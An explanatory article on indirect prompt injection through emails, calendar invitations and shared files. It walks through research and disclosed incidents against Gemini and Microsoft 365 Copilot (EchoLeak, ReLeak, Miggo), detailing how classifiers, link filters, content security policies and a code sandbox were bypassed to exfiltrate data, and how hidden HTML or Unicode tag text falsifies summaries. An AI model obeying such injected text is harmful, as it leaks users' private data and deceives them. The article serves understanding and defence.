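# Emails, calendar invitations and other third-party content as a route for instructions to AI assistants

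## How other people's content reaches an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a product, built on a language model, that reads a user's content and may act for the user. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT can search a mailbox or read a shared file once the user connects them to it, and some versions can also send messages or change appointments. Other people write most of what is in a mailbox and much of what is in a calendar. Third-party content is anything the assistant reads that neither its user nor its developer wrote. A language model receives both instructions and information as text, so it may act on a stranger's sentence as if the user had written it. Researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for text in third-party content that makes an assistant do something its user did not ask for.

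### The context

A language model produces each output from its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment. In an assistant, this context comes from several sources. The developer writes a system prompt with standing instructions on the assistant's role and the tools it may use. The user types a request, and the software around the model adds whatever it has fetched from the mailbox, calendar or files. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes how application frameworks combine these texts by filling in templates in which the developer's text alternates with values that arrive at run time. The model receives the result as "one flat token stream" (tokens are the words and word fragments on which models operate) and must infer which parts carry authority. According to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), material of every trust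 level also passes through the same layers of the network, so the architecture has no hard boundary between instructions and data.

Developers use role tags to mark each stretch of text as system prompt, user message, model output or tool result. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes these tags as the intended defence, since the model should use text with a tool tag as information and never follow it as an instruction. To test whether the tags work this way inside the model, the researchers wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained small classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same in every class, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. Yet when tag and style disagreed, the classifiers followed the style, and mostly identified text that sounded like a user's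 message as user text even inside a tool tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an assistant leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that gave the attacker the intended result) rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but the researchers measured the confusion before the model generated any tokens, so it cannot be a by-product of the answer. Role tags are therefore hints to the model, and are not enforced the way an operating system enforces file permissions.

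Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, give a compact notation for the context of an email assistant at step *t* of its work:

C_t = (P_sys, I_u, M_t, Ω)

P_sys is the system prompt. I_u is the user's current instruction, for instance to summarise the latest emails. M_t is the mailbox content available to the model at step *t*, including message bodies, headers and attachments. Ω is the set of available tools, such as searching, drafting, sending and deleting. The assistant may start with M_t empty and make a tool call, which asks the surrounding software to do something, such as search the mailbox. The result is added to the context for the next step. At every step the model interprets the situation from C_t and then selects either an email operation or a safe fallback, such as a refusal or a plain answer. The same request from the same user can therefore lead to different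 actions, depending on which emails have entered the context.

An outsider can write only one of the four terms, M_t, and only part of that. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows only the victim's email address. This attacker has no access to the victim's device, password, mail server or assistant software, and cannot alter P_sys, I_u or Ω. Ω limits the harm, because a misled assistant can do only what its permissions allow. The notation makes the system look slightly better than it is by showing the four terms as separate inputs. The model receives them run together, so anything an outsider writes in M_t reaches it in the same form as the developer's text.

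### What an outsider can write, and how it gets in

The fields open to an outsider are the ordinary ones that any correspondent fills in.

| Item | Fields the sender writes | A request that can bring them into the context |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Subject, body, quoted thread, attachments | "Summarise my new mail" |
| Calendar invitation | Title, description, location | "What is on tomorrow?" |
| Shared file | File name, text of the file | "Find the budget document" |

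Even short fields can carry instructions to an assistant. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a study of Google's Gemini assistants, lists email subjects, event titles and the names of shared files as entry points. The quoted thread in an email is another, and is easy to overlook. Mail programs usually paste earlier messages below a reply as plain text, which the sender can edit or invent, so a line that appears to come from a colleague may come from the stranger who sent the email.

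Knowing someone's email address is enough to send them content, because the recipient's mail server accepts messages from strangers without asking the recipient first. Calendar invitations arrive the same way, though the user's settings determine whether one appears on the calendar before the user replies. Nassi and colleagues assess that such an attack requires a laptop, the skills of a computing graduate, less than a day of preparation and the victim's email address. The sender may also be someone the user knows. Nassi and colleagues mention a spouse, a boss or a former friend, and *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole threat model on legitimate participants, such as vendors, buyers and contributors to a software project, who have a normal reason to supply the content that the assistant reads.

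A message in the mailbox reaches the assistant only when it is added to the context. Sometimes the user adds it by opening an email and asking for a summary. Sometimes the assistant runs a search, say for last week's invoice, and the software returns every match, including any message that an outsider worded to match. Many products also keep an index of documents and, for each question, automatically add the passages that seem most relevant, without the user choosing or even seeing them. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that an attacker can plant a document in such an index long before anyone asks the question that retrieves it. A check on what the user types will not catch the document, which can affect every user whose query matches.

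Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint told IEEE Spectrum that an assistant with access to an inbox can also act on an email the instant it arrives. Security researchers call an attack zero-click if the victim does not have to click on or open the malicious item. Nassi and colleagues call their attacks "1/2-click" because the victim does have to ask about meetings or emails, but most people check these several times a day.

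### Direct and indirect injection

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. At that time the attacker was the user, who typed something into a chatbot to make it ignore its developer's instructions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this direct injection, in which the user is the attacker, from indirect injection, in which the user is the victim.

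Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, they noted, everyone had assumed that the malicious prompt came from the user. In the new attack, the attacker places prompts in data that an application is likely to retrieve while answering someone else, and can thereby influence that person's system remotely. They explained that retrieval blurs the distinction between data and instructions, so processing untrusted text becomes similar to running untrusted code. They distinguished passive delivery, where the attacker leaves the text on a web page for a search to find, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it, for example in an email to someone whose mail program uses a language model. A user may also introduce the text unknowingly by copying it from a website and pasting it into a chat.

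To show that this was feasible, Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. It had tools for searching, reading the current web page, reading and sending email, consulting an address book and storing notes, all of which returned prepared content. In one demonstration the assistant read an incoming email, looked up the user's contacts and sent the injected text on to them. The group also tested Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search chatbot, on web pages they had altered locally. Injected text steered the models. The chat interface filtered out certain prompts when a user typed them but not when they arrived inside retrieved content, and in most cases the effect of an injection lasted for the rest of the session. These were demonstrations without success rates, on models that are now more than three years old, so they are weak evidence of how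 often an attack would work today. Later work has kept the same three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an assistant that carries it out, and an outside source that the assistant consults.

The definition has shifted in one respect since 2023. Greshake and colleagues wrote of injected prompts, which suggests that one could recognise an injection by its wording. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) instead defines an injection by its source's lack of legitimate authority to direct the system. The change makes sense because the same wording can be legitimate in one context and not in another. *The Devil is in the Context*, by Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), describes a document with a line asking the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. That line is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has told the assistant to carry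 out the document's instructions. Similarly, an email request for details of a stock market flotation may be routine from a colleague but an attack from an outsider.

Zhang and colleagues go further and count some texts as injections even if they contain no instruction. In their example, a buyer writes in a complaint that they are due a refund of $1,074.99, while the platform's order record authorises $899.99. If the user has told the assistant to settle the refund by the order record, the buyer has no say over the amount, and the false figure counts as an injection. If the user only wants to know what reason the buyer gives, a false reason is ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for that answer. On this view, whether a text is an injection depends on the delegation, meaning what the user has authorised the assistant to do and whom it may rely on to do it.

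### Phishing and SQL injection

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* explains prompt injection to users by comparing it to phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving away passwords or money. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective recent attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than blunt orders to disregard earlier instructions. They use a plausible story and a business-like tone. The paper likens the assistant to a customer service worker who acts for an employer but deals all day with outsiders, some of whom lie. Spotting an attack is then about as hard as spotting a lie, often without the facts needed to check it.

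Prompt injection differs from phishing in who is deceived and why. The Decoder calls the comparison misleading because phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, while injection exploits the way language models are built. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, make a similar point with the example of a drive-through customer who slips a demand for the contents of the cash drawer into an order for a burger. No employee would hand over the money, but a language model may well comply. Training people to be suspicious, the usual remedy for phishing, therefore addresses the wrong party, since the user may never see the message on which the assistant acted. This does not refute OpenAI's observation, because the kind of wording that works on people may also be the most effective way to exploit a weakness in the model's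 construction.

The comparison with SQL injection is older and gave prompt injection its name. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. SQL injection becomes possible when a program pastes a visitor's entry from a web form straight into a query, so that the database engine runs part of the entry as a command. The two problems have similar causes, which Brodt and colleagues trace to a lack of separation between commands and input, but their remedies differ. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in a December 2025 post for the centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that programmers stop SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so the engine never interprets the entry as an instruction, whatever it contains. Nothing comparable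 exists for a language model, which only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark the data for it, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

David C concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection. His account of how present models work is hard to fault, but the "never" is a forecast, and he words it cautiously. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges gets to act on their behalf.

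SQL injection and prompt injection also differ in their effects. Brodt and colleagues note that SQL injection has deterministic results and mostly stays within the database. The reach of a prompt injection depends on the application's permissions and tools, and its outcome can vary between attempts, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that the next will fail.

### A question about tomorrow's calendar

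Suppose that a user asks an assistant what is on tomorrow's calendar, and that a stranger has sent an invitation for that day which now sits among the other appointments. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) prints an event of this type as the software returns it. In shortened form, with a placeholder for the injected text, it looks like this:

```
title: Introductory meeting
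start_time: 15:00
end_time: 16:30
location: Meeting Room 2
description: Introductory meeting with the clients.
             [SENTENCE ADDRESSED TO THE ASSISTANT]
```

The notation of Wu and colleagues fits the case if M_t stands for calendar content instead of mail.

1. At the outset the context holds the system prompt, the descriptions of the tools and the user's question. M_t is empty, and no outsider has contributed a word.
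2. The model cannot answer from this, so it outputs a tool call, `get_day_calendar_events`, with tomorrow's date.
3. The software runs the call with the user's own access rights. The calendar returns all the events of the day, the stranger's among them.
4. The software converts the events to text and adds them to the context, probably inside a tool tag. The bracketed sentence now stands in the same sequence as the developer's instructions and the user's question.
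5. The model produces its next output from the whole sequence.

In the harmless case, that output is a list of appointments, perhaps with a remark that one description contains an odd sentence. The injection is present, but the attack has failed. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, because detecting injected text does not show that the text controlled the response. In the harmful case, the output is another tool call that the user never requested, for instance to send an email. In a simple design, the software will carry out this call exactly as it carried out the calendar lookup. Both calls come from the same model in the same format, and neither includes provenance, meaning reliable information about who wrote the text that prompted it. The user may then receive a correct list of tomorrow's meetings and notice nothing.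 Nassi and colleagues asked Gemini the same sort of question, with their own invitations in the calendar.

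## What has been demonstrated through invitations and emails

Nassi and colleagues sent calendar invitations to their own Google accounts and then asked Gemini about the week's events. Depending on the invitation's contents, Gemini deleted an appointment, opened a window in a flat or joined a video call. The other three main documented cases, all reported since by other researchers, are a different invitation attack on Gemini and two sets of email attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software.

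| Case | What the outsider sent | Request that brought it into the context | What followed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, August 2025 | Calendar invitations | A question about coming events | Gemini deleted events, operated home devices and leaked event titles | Google added confirmations, link checks and a classifier |
| Gemini, January 2026 | A calendar invitation | A question about the schedule | Gemini copied private meetings into a new event | Google fixed the flaw |
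| Copilot ("EchoLeak"), June 2025 | One email | A work question that matched the email | Internal data went to an outside server | Microsoft fixed the flaw |
| Copilot ("ReLeak"), December 2026 | An email | A normal request, such as help with the inbox | Internal data could leave by three routes | Microsoft patched all three |

### Invitations to Gemini users

At the time of the study, in early 2025, Gemini consisted of a central model called the orchestrator and specialised components for the calendar, mail, files, home devices and other services. The orchestrator planned the work and started the components it needed. Nassi and colleagues put their injections in the titles of invitations. When a user asked about coming events, the orchestrator started the calendar component and received the injected text along with the real appointments.

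They sort the possible effects into five classes. The impact ratings in the table follow the study's own criteria.

| Class | How it works | Effects | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The text influences one conversation | Gemini read out abuse, or promoted a crowdfunding project | Moderate for abuse, minor for promotion |
| Long-term memory poisoning | The text enters Gemini's saved information and influences later conversations | Disinformation | Minor |
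| Tool misuse | The component that read the invitation also carries out the action | Gemini deleted or added events | Minor |
| Automatic agent invocation | A different component carries out the action | Gemini switched on a boiler, operated lights, opened windows | Moderate for boiler and lights, critical for windows |
| Automatic app invocation | Gemini opens another app on an Android phone | Gemini streamed video through Zoom, and revealed the user's location and event titles through the browser | Critical for video, severe for event titles, moderate for location |

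The evidence is less direct for some of the paper's fourteen scenarios than for others. For disinformation through saved memory, the researchers rely on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. For phishing, they extrapolate from their promotion test, in which Gemini showed the user a clickable link chosen by the attacker. A link to a fraudulent login page would presumably have appeared just as easily, and people may trust it more because it comes from their own assistant. The test did not measure how many people would then enter a password.

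The researchers used two invitations to leak the event titles. One led Gemini to compose a web address containing the titles of the day's events, and the other led it to open that address in the phone's browser. A server the researchers controlled then received the titles as part of the address. Phone assistants routinely open web pages, but this function becomes an exfiltration channel, a route by which private data can travel from the user's account to an outsider, once an attacker can influence what the address contains.

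To prevent one component from starting another, Google let only the orchestrator start components, and each component shared its output but not its context. However, that output included event titles, and therefore the injection. The researchers delayed the action by tying it to an ordinary remark the user was likely to make later, such as a word of thanks. When the user thanked Gemini for listing the appointments, the orchestrator started the home component, as Google's rule allowed, and the boiler came on. The delay also hides the cause, because a user who sees the boiler come on after saying "thank you" has little reason to suspect a meeting title.

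Google offers a stricter calendar setting that adds invitations only from known senders, but warns that it may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default. The stricter setting would also not block malicious invitations from a spouse or colleague.

The researchers rated the risks using a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a security standard for cars. The method combines the likelihood of an attack with its impact. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 most favours the attacker. Nearly all the attacks received the same scores: equipment 3, expertise 2, window of opportunity 3, knowledge of the target 2, preparation time 3 and user interaction 2.

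L = (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

An average score of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". Phishing scores 0 for user interaction because the victim has to supply personal details. Its average is about 2.2, which makes it "likely". Impact is the highest of four ratings, for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. A matrix combines likelihood and impact into a risk level, and 73% of the threats were rated between high and critical.

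A "very likely" rating means only that an attack is easy to mount and takes few resources, because none of the six scores measures how often injections work or how often anybody tries them. In the matrix, any attack rated "likely" or "very likely" is at least a high risk if its impact is moderate or worse. The 73% therefore depends mostly on the impact ratings, which tend towards the severe end because a single factor is enough to justify a severe rating. An open window is rated critical because somebody could photograph the resident through it, and even the boiler is rated a high risk.

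Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. According to Google's statement, which Nassi, Cohen and Yair reproduce in full on their project website, the company extended its requests for user approval to risky operations on mail and files, across applications and on devices. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to filter out malicious instructions. Google then reran the original attacks with many variations and considered the defences robust, though the statement contains no figures. Google also called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on working products.

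Google had already described similar protections in a blog post, but according to the paper they were either ineffective or not yet deployed during the study. The researchers estimate that mitigations reduce the risk to between very low and medium, but they calculated this with the same matrix, so the estimate has the same weaknesses. The researchers attacked only their own accounts, and Google mentioned no affected users in its statement.

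In January 2026, months after these fixes, Miggo Security reported another invitation attack on Gemini. An outsider sent an invitation with an injection in its description, which Gemini read when the user asked an ordinary question about their schedule. Gemini then created a new calendar event, wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into it and gave the user a harmless answer. In many company calendars, the outsider could open the new event and read the summary. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

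In the Miggo case, the data never had to leave Google Calendar. The leak contained no link, so better detection of suspicious links, one of Google's main improvements in 2025, does not help against it. Creating an event is also one of a calendar assistant's most routine actions. This event was harmful because the company's sharing settings let an outsider see it, and a check on the action alone could easily miss that.

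### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question by retrieving material that seems relevant from their mailbox, files, chat history and the organisation's internal websites. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot then searches that email too. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how Aim Labs, the research group of the company Aim Security, exploited this to send internal data to an outside server. The flaw is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack, describe it as a chain of bypasses, in which a single email got past all of the several protections Microsoft had put in place.

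Copilot first had to retrieve the email. Retrieval systems commonly split a long text into passages, represent each as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together, and select the passages nearest to the question. An email about one subject is near only a few questions, so Aim Labs sent a long one covering many subjects employees might ask Copilot about, such as onboarding and leave. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. Ravia acknowledges that the group did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked internally, and he assumes a system of this common type to explain the result.

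The email also had to get past a classifier that Microsoft uses to stop injections, which it calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), before they reach the model. Aim Labs worded the email as if its instructions were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier did not flag it. Ravia attributes the failure to a shortage of realistic training examples, given the enormous range of topics, tones and languages an injection can use. More examples would probably help, but they would not remove the difficulty Chang and colleagues raised with their line about where to send a report.

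Once in the context, the text directed Copilot to put sensitive information into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. There is no legitimate reason for an email from outside the organisation to draw on the contents of an internal file, however the email is worded. Ravia therefore recommends that defenders look for untrusted text drawing on trusted data and rely less on suspicious phrasing. His company was selling a product for this purpose, so his advice calls for some caution, but the distinction holds up regardless of the product.

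The next obstacle was a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Aim Labs found that it missed some less common ways of writing a link. Somebody would still have to click the link, so the group had Copilot output an image instead, because a browser fetches images automatically. But the browser blocked the image because its content security policy, which lists the sites from which a web page may load material, did not include the attacker's server.

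Several of Microsoft's own services were on the list, and some would fetch an outside address on request. Aim Labs first found such a feature in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams feature did not require this, and the route through it used only normal operations of the browser and Teams. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the private data in the address.

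Copilot usually cites the sources of its answers, which might have alerted the user to a strange email. Aim Labs asked Copilot not to mention the email, using compliance as a pretext, and Copilot left it out.

Ravia calls EchoLeak zero-click, although the victim has to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. The "1/2-click" attacks of Nassi and colleagues required much the same, so the two labels make the attacks sound more different than they are. The difference is that questions on many subjects could trigger EchoLeak.

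Some claims that EchoLeak was new also need qualifying. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, by which they mean an attack on a product in service, not on actual victims. Ravia says that earlier attacks depended on the user pointing the assistant to a malicious item, or could extract only very restricted data. Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as an extended version of a pattern already familiar from a dozen products, in which an injection gets a model to put private data in a link to the attacker's server. Both descriptions are fair, since the pattern was old but Aim Labs had got it past the protections of a major office product without needing the user to click.

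Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Fortune (2025) that his team spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. That time went into discovering the route, and someone who already knew it could have sent the email far more quickly. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the estimate by Nassi and colleagues that an attack on Gemini takes less than a day to prepare.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Willison noted on 11 June that the fix was being rolled out. According to Ravia, no setting available to a company's administrators could have prevented the attack, and Microsoft confirmed that it had affected no customers. Ravia's report does not describe the fix, so readers could not tell whether Microsoft had closed only the route through Teams or also looked for other services that would pass data on.

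### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the research group became Cato AI Labs. The group returned to Copilot, this time using AI programs to generate and test malicious prompts. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published by Cato on 3 December, reported three new ways to extract data with an email. As with EchoLeak, the victim did not have to open the email, and Copilot read it while handling a normal request. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* adds that the victim did not have to approve any action either.

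Microsoft's protections against injection had some effect, since Copilot refused when the email gave it a direct order. But it complied when the email presented the same demand as a routine business requirement that it supposedly had to meet to complete the user's task. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* quotes Cato's explanation that Copilot "treated the retrieved content as authority over its actions". The EchoLeak email had used a similar disguise, with instructions that seemed to address an employee. Both attacks succeeded because the emails read like ordinary office correspondence, and a filter that blocked all such correspondence would make the assistant useless for office work.

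Once Copilot had the data, it could leave by any of the three routes.

- **An image in the answer (CVE-2026-124115).** Copilot put private information into the address of an image. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, fetched the address and so passed the information to the attacker's server. Microsoft patched this on 15 November 2026.
- **A generated document (CVE-2026-124132).** Copilot created a file containing an address with private information in it, and saved it to the company's online storage. A Microsoft background service then processed the file and visited the address. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Microsoft patched it on 11 November.
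- **The code interpreter (CVE-2026-78501).** Copilot can run short programs in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to have no connection to the outside. The researchers found ways around the restriction, and a program sent the data straight to their server. Microsoft patched this on 17 September and rated its severity at 8.6 out of 10.

The image route resembles EchoLeak most closely. TechRadar names Teams as the service that passed on the data, but Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* both name Bing. TechRadar also says Microsoft introduced the restriction on images in response to EchoLeak. Ravia's report contradicts this, since Aim Labs had already had to get around that restriction in 2025. Ravia also printed the list of permitted sites, so it had been public since the first report that Bing was one of them. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data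 theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes how Varonis researchers used Bing in the same way in SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw with a 2026 number. That attack started when the victim clicked a malicious link.

The document route is harder to notice because the leak does not depend on the chat in which it began. Punto Informatico reports that the background service could send the data after the conversation had ended. A filter on Copilot's visible answers would miss the leak, and closing the window would not stop it. The service was processing a new file, which is its normal function.

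Unlike the other two, the code interpreter did not need a Microsoft service to forward the data. According to Punto Informatico, Microsoft's documentation said that the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. It did not, so a failure of conventional security added to the weakness of the language model. Microsoft could fix the sandbox without making Copilot any better at recognising an injection.

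According to Infosecurity Magazine, each route worked independently, and Cato did not demonstrate all three together. Microsoft received the reports between 29 July and 20 August and had finished patching by mid-November, so no fix took more than about three and a half months. The EchoLeak fix had taken from January to June. Cato's researchers carried out these attacks themselves and knew of no customers who had been attacked this way, although TechRadar's headline refers to hackers and a "campaign".

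Cato's researchers concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. The evidence supports the narrower criticism that, even after Microsoft fixed a publicised flaw, an email could still direct Copilot and data could still leave through Microsoft's own services. But Copilot refused the blunt version of the request, and Microsoft repaired the new flaws faster than the old one. Two of the three routes relied on Copilot's ability to write files and run code, which a simple question-and-answer tool lacks. Adding functions at this rate can make a product more exposed even while its filters improve.

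### Comparing the cases

In every case the assistant already had permission to read the private material, and the attacker used injected instructions to exploit that permission. This is the confused deputy problem that David C described, triggered here by an everyday question from the employee or the calendar's owner. Most of the leaks passed through something the vendor or the user had good reason to trust: the phone's browser, a shared calendar, Teams, Bing or a service that processes files. Blocking unknown websites does not stop a leak if a permitted service will contact those sites on request, or if the outsider can read the data in the calendar itself.

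The vendors' fixes are hard to judge from outside. Google's confirmations apply to many sensitive actions, whatever text prompted them, whereas a patch to the code interpreter blocks one route for getting data out. A narrow patch is still useful because it stops a known attack. But ReLeak came after the fix for EchoLeak, and Miggo's attack came after Google's 2025 work, so not knowing of a working route is poor evidence that none exists.

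A single successful demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work. A video of a boiler switching on does not show how many attempts came before it. Ravia gives no attack success rate for EchoLeak, so his report cannot be used to calculate what share of employees would have lost data. Researchers choose the product and the wording, revise an attack until it works, and then publish the version that works. This is the right way to find flaws, but it would give a badly skewed estimate of the average risk.

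The results also become outdated quickly. Each concerns one product as it was during the weeks of testing, and a vendor can replace the model, filters or tools behind an assistant at any time. Once a vendor fixes the flaw, outsiders can no longer repeat the original attack on the live service. The two Copilot studies come closest to a repeated measurement, because the same group tested the same product about a year and a half apart. But the group used different methods the second time and was looking for new routes, so the increase from one published attack chain to three does not mean that Copilot had become three times as vulnerable.

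Microsoft's assurance that EchoLeak harmed nobody is stronger evidence than Cato's statement that it knew of no affected customers. Cato, a security company, would know only of cases it happened to hear about. Microsoft runs the services the data would have passed through and may have records of the requests, though Ravia repeats the assurance without giving the evidence for it. Victims might not have noticed an attack, because they need not have opened the email, and in EchoLeak Copilot's answer would not have mentioned it.

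## Removing text that the reader cannot see

An employee who opened the EchoLeak email would have found ordinary office prose. An outsider can also include hidden text, which the mail program does not display but the assistant still receives. Security specialists disagree about where to stop injections. One view is that an assistant should read only what its user could see, so developers should remove hidden text before the model receives the content.

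The argument for removing hidden text is that an assistant reading someone's mail stands in for a human reader, who would see only the displayed message. A sender who shows the person one text and the assistant another deceives the person about their own correspondence, whatever the second text contains. The developer can therefore remove hidden text without deciding whether it is an instruction, which Microsoft's classifier failed to do correctly in EchoLeak.

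Cleaning also happens before the model runs. Ordinary code does it the same way every time, so a sender cannot persuade it with a plausible business reason, as Cato's researchers did with Copilot. It works with any model. It also helps users who doubt a summary, because they can open the message and look for the sentence behind it. Without cleaning, that sentence might be invisible, and opening the message would falsely reassure them.

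### Why the two texts differ

Most emails use HTML, the markup language of web pages, which mixes words with tags and styling rules that set fonts, colours and positions. A mail program renders the message by applying these rules and drawing the result on the screen. The software around an assistant does not need to display the message, so it often skips rendering and takes the words directly from the HTML source.

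In ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, Syed Hassan Faizan of the security company Forcepoint says that language models handle raw HTML badly, so a separate program commonly extracts all the readable text, visible and hidden, and gives it to the model as plain text. He was talking about an assistant that browses the web, but an HTML email poses the same problem. Extraction removes the styling, which was the only evidence of what the reader could not see. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) suggests a simple remedy, a standing instruction to ignore visually hidden content, but a model that receives only plain text cannot tell which sentences were hidden.

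An email summariser can send a model much more text than the reader sees. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney counted the characters in a test email he had prepared. Outlook displayed 537, while the summariser sent 1,009 to the model. The other 472, nearly half of the total, were hidden.

### Kinds of hidden text

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, an email security company, found four techniques frequently used to hide instructions for assistants. All four also have ordinary uses.

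| Kind | Why the reader misses it | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible styling | The mail program draws the text too small or too faint to see, or does not draw it | Preview lines, labels for screen readers |
| Comments in the markup | The mail program skips them | Notes between people who build email templates |
| Invisible characters | The characters have no visible shape | Line breaking, joining letters, some emojis |
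| Encoded strings | The reader sees a meaningless string, if anything | Embedded images and attachments |

The invisible characters come from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character a computer can store. Some, called zero-width characters, control where software may break a line or how it joins neighbouring letters. Others, called tag characters, are invisible copies of the letters, digits and punctuation on an English keyboard. Unicode originally included them to mark the language of a text, a use now largely obsolete (Microsoft, 2026). A sentence written in tag characters takes up no space on most screens, but a language model may still be able to read it. Security researchers call hiding text this way ASCII smuggling, after the older character set that the tags duplicate.

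Whether text is invisible depends partly on the software that displays it. Programs are officially supposed to show nothing for a tag character, but a reader commenting on Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) reported a question mark in a box in one program and a blank space in another. Pangea's *Phishing for Gemini* mentions white text that became visible when a reader switched to dark mode. A developer who wants to give the assistant what the user sees must therefore choose a particular program and settings.

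Hidden text also has legitimate uses, which makes removing it more complicated. Newsletters often begin with a preview line that users see beside the subject in the inbox but that the sender hides in the opened message. Accessibility labels describe images and buttons for people who use a screen reader, and sighted users usually don't encounter them. If an email consists mainly of pictures, these labels may be the only text that states what is on offer, and an assistant without them would have little to summarise.

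Programs also display some text that few people read, such as the end of a long event description, the later entries in a list that the app collapses, or an old quoted thread far below a two-line reply. The user could see this text by clicking or scrolling, so a rule based on what is visible would leave it in. Removing it would be worse than leaving it in, because people ask assistants to summarise long threads that they don't want to read.

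### Email summaries falsified by hidden text

Figueroa's report of July 2025 describes an attack that a researcher had submitted to 0din. Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought* identifies 0din as Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who find flaws in AI products. The researcher sent an email with an instruction in invisible text. When the recipient opened the email and asked Gemini for a summary, Gemini added a warning that the recipient's password was no longer safe and gave a telephone number to call. The warning looked as if it came from Google. The email needed no link or attachment, which spam filters and wary readers look for first. 0din rated the social impact as moderate because a sender could reach many people through bulk mail, but each of them would still have to ask for the summary and act on it.

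Google told reporters that it had not seen anyone use the trick outside tests. According to Android Authority, Google said its protections include continually training its models against malicious instructions and removing suspicious links from summaries. Removing links would not have stopped this warning, which relied on a telephone number. Figueroa also proposes scanning summaries for telephone numbers and urgent security language, but such a scan would flag summaries of genuine messages from a bank or a dentist too.

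Permiso, a security company, got Microsoft's Copilot to produce a similar false alert and noted that a sender could hide the text that caused it in the same way. eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* explains that this might work better than ordinary phishing because the false alert appears to come from the assistant, in an interface the user already trusts. That is plausible, but these demonstrations tested only the assistants, not how people respond to the alerts.

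Gibney's experiment, which Forcepoint published in August 2026, is smaller in scope and better measured. He built an Outlook add-in that combined an email's headers and body into one text, sent it to the model Claude Haiku 4.5 with a one-line request for a summary, and displayed the answer. He prepared two emails that looked almost identical in Outlook, but one contained hidden text that gave a different date and invoice amount and instructed the model not to mention the discrepancy. He chose four outcomes to check before running the test, then put each email through the system ten times. All ten summaries of the doctored email gave the false date and the false amount of €46,200, left out a named contact and a deadline that were visible in the message, and gave no hint of a conflict. All ten summaries of the clean email included the contact and the deadline, and none contained the false details.

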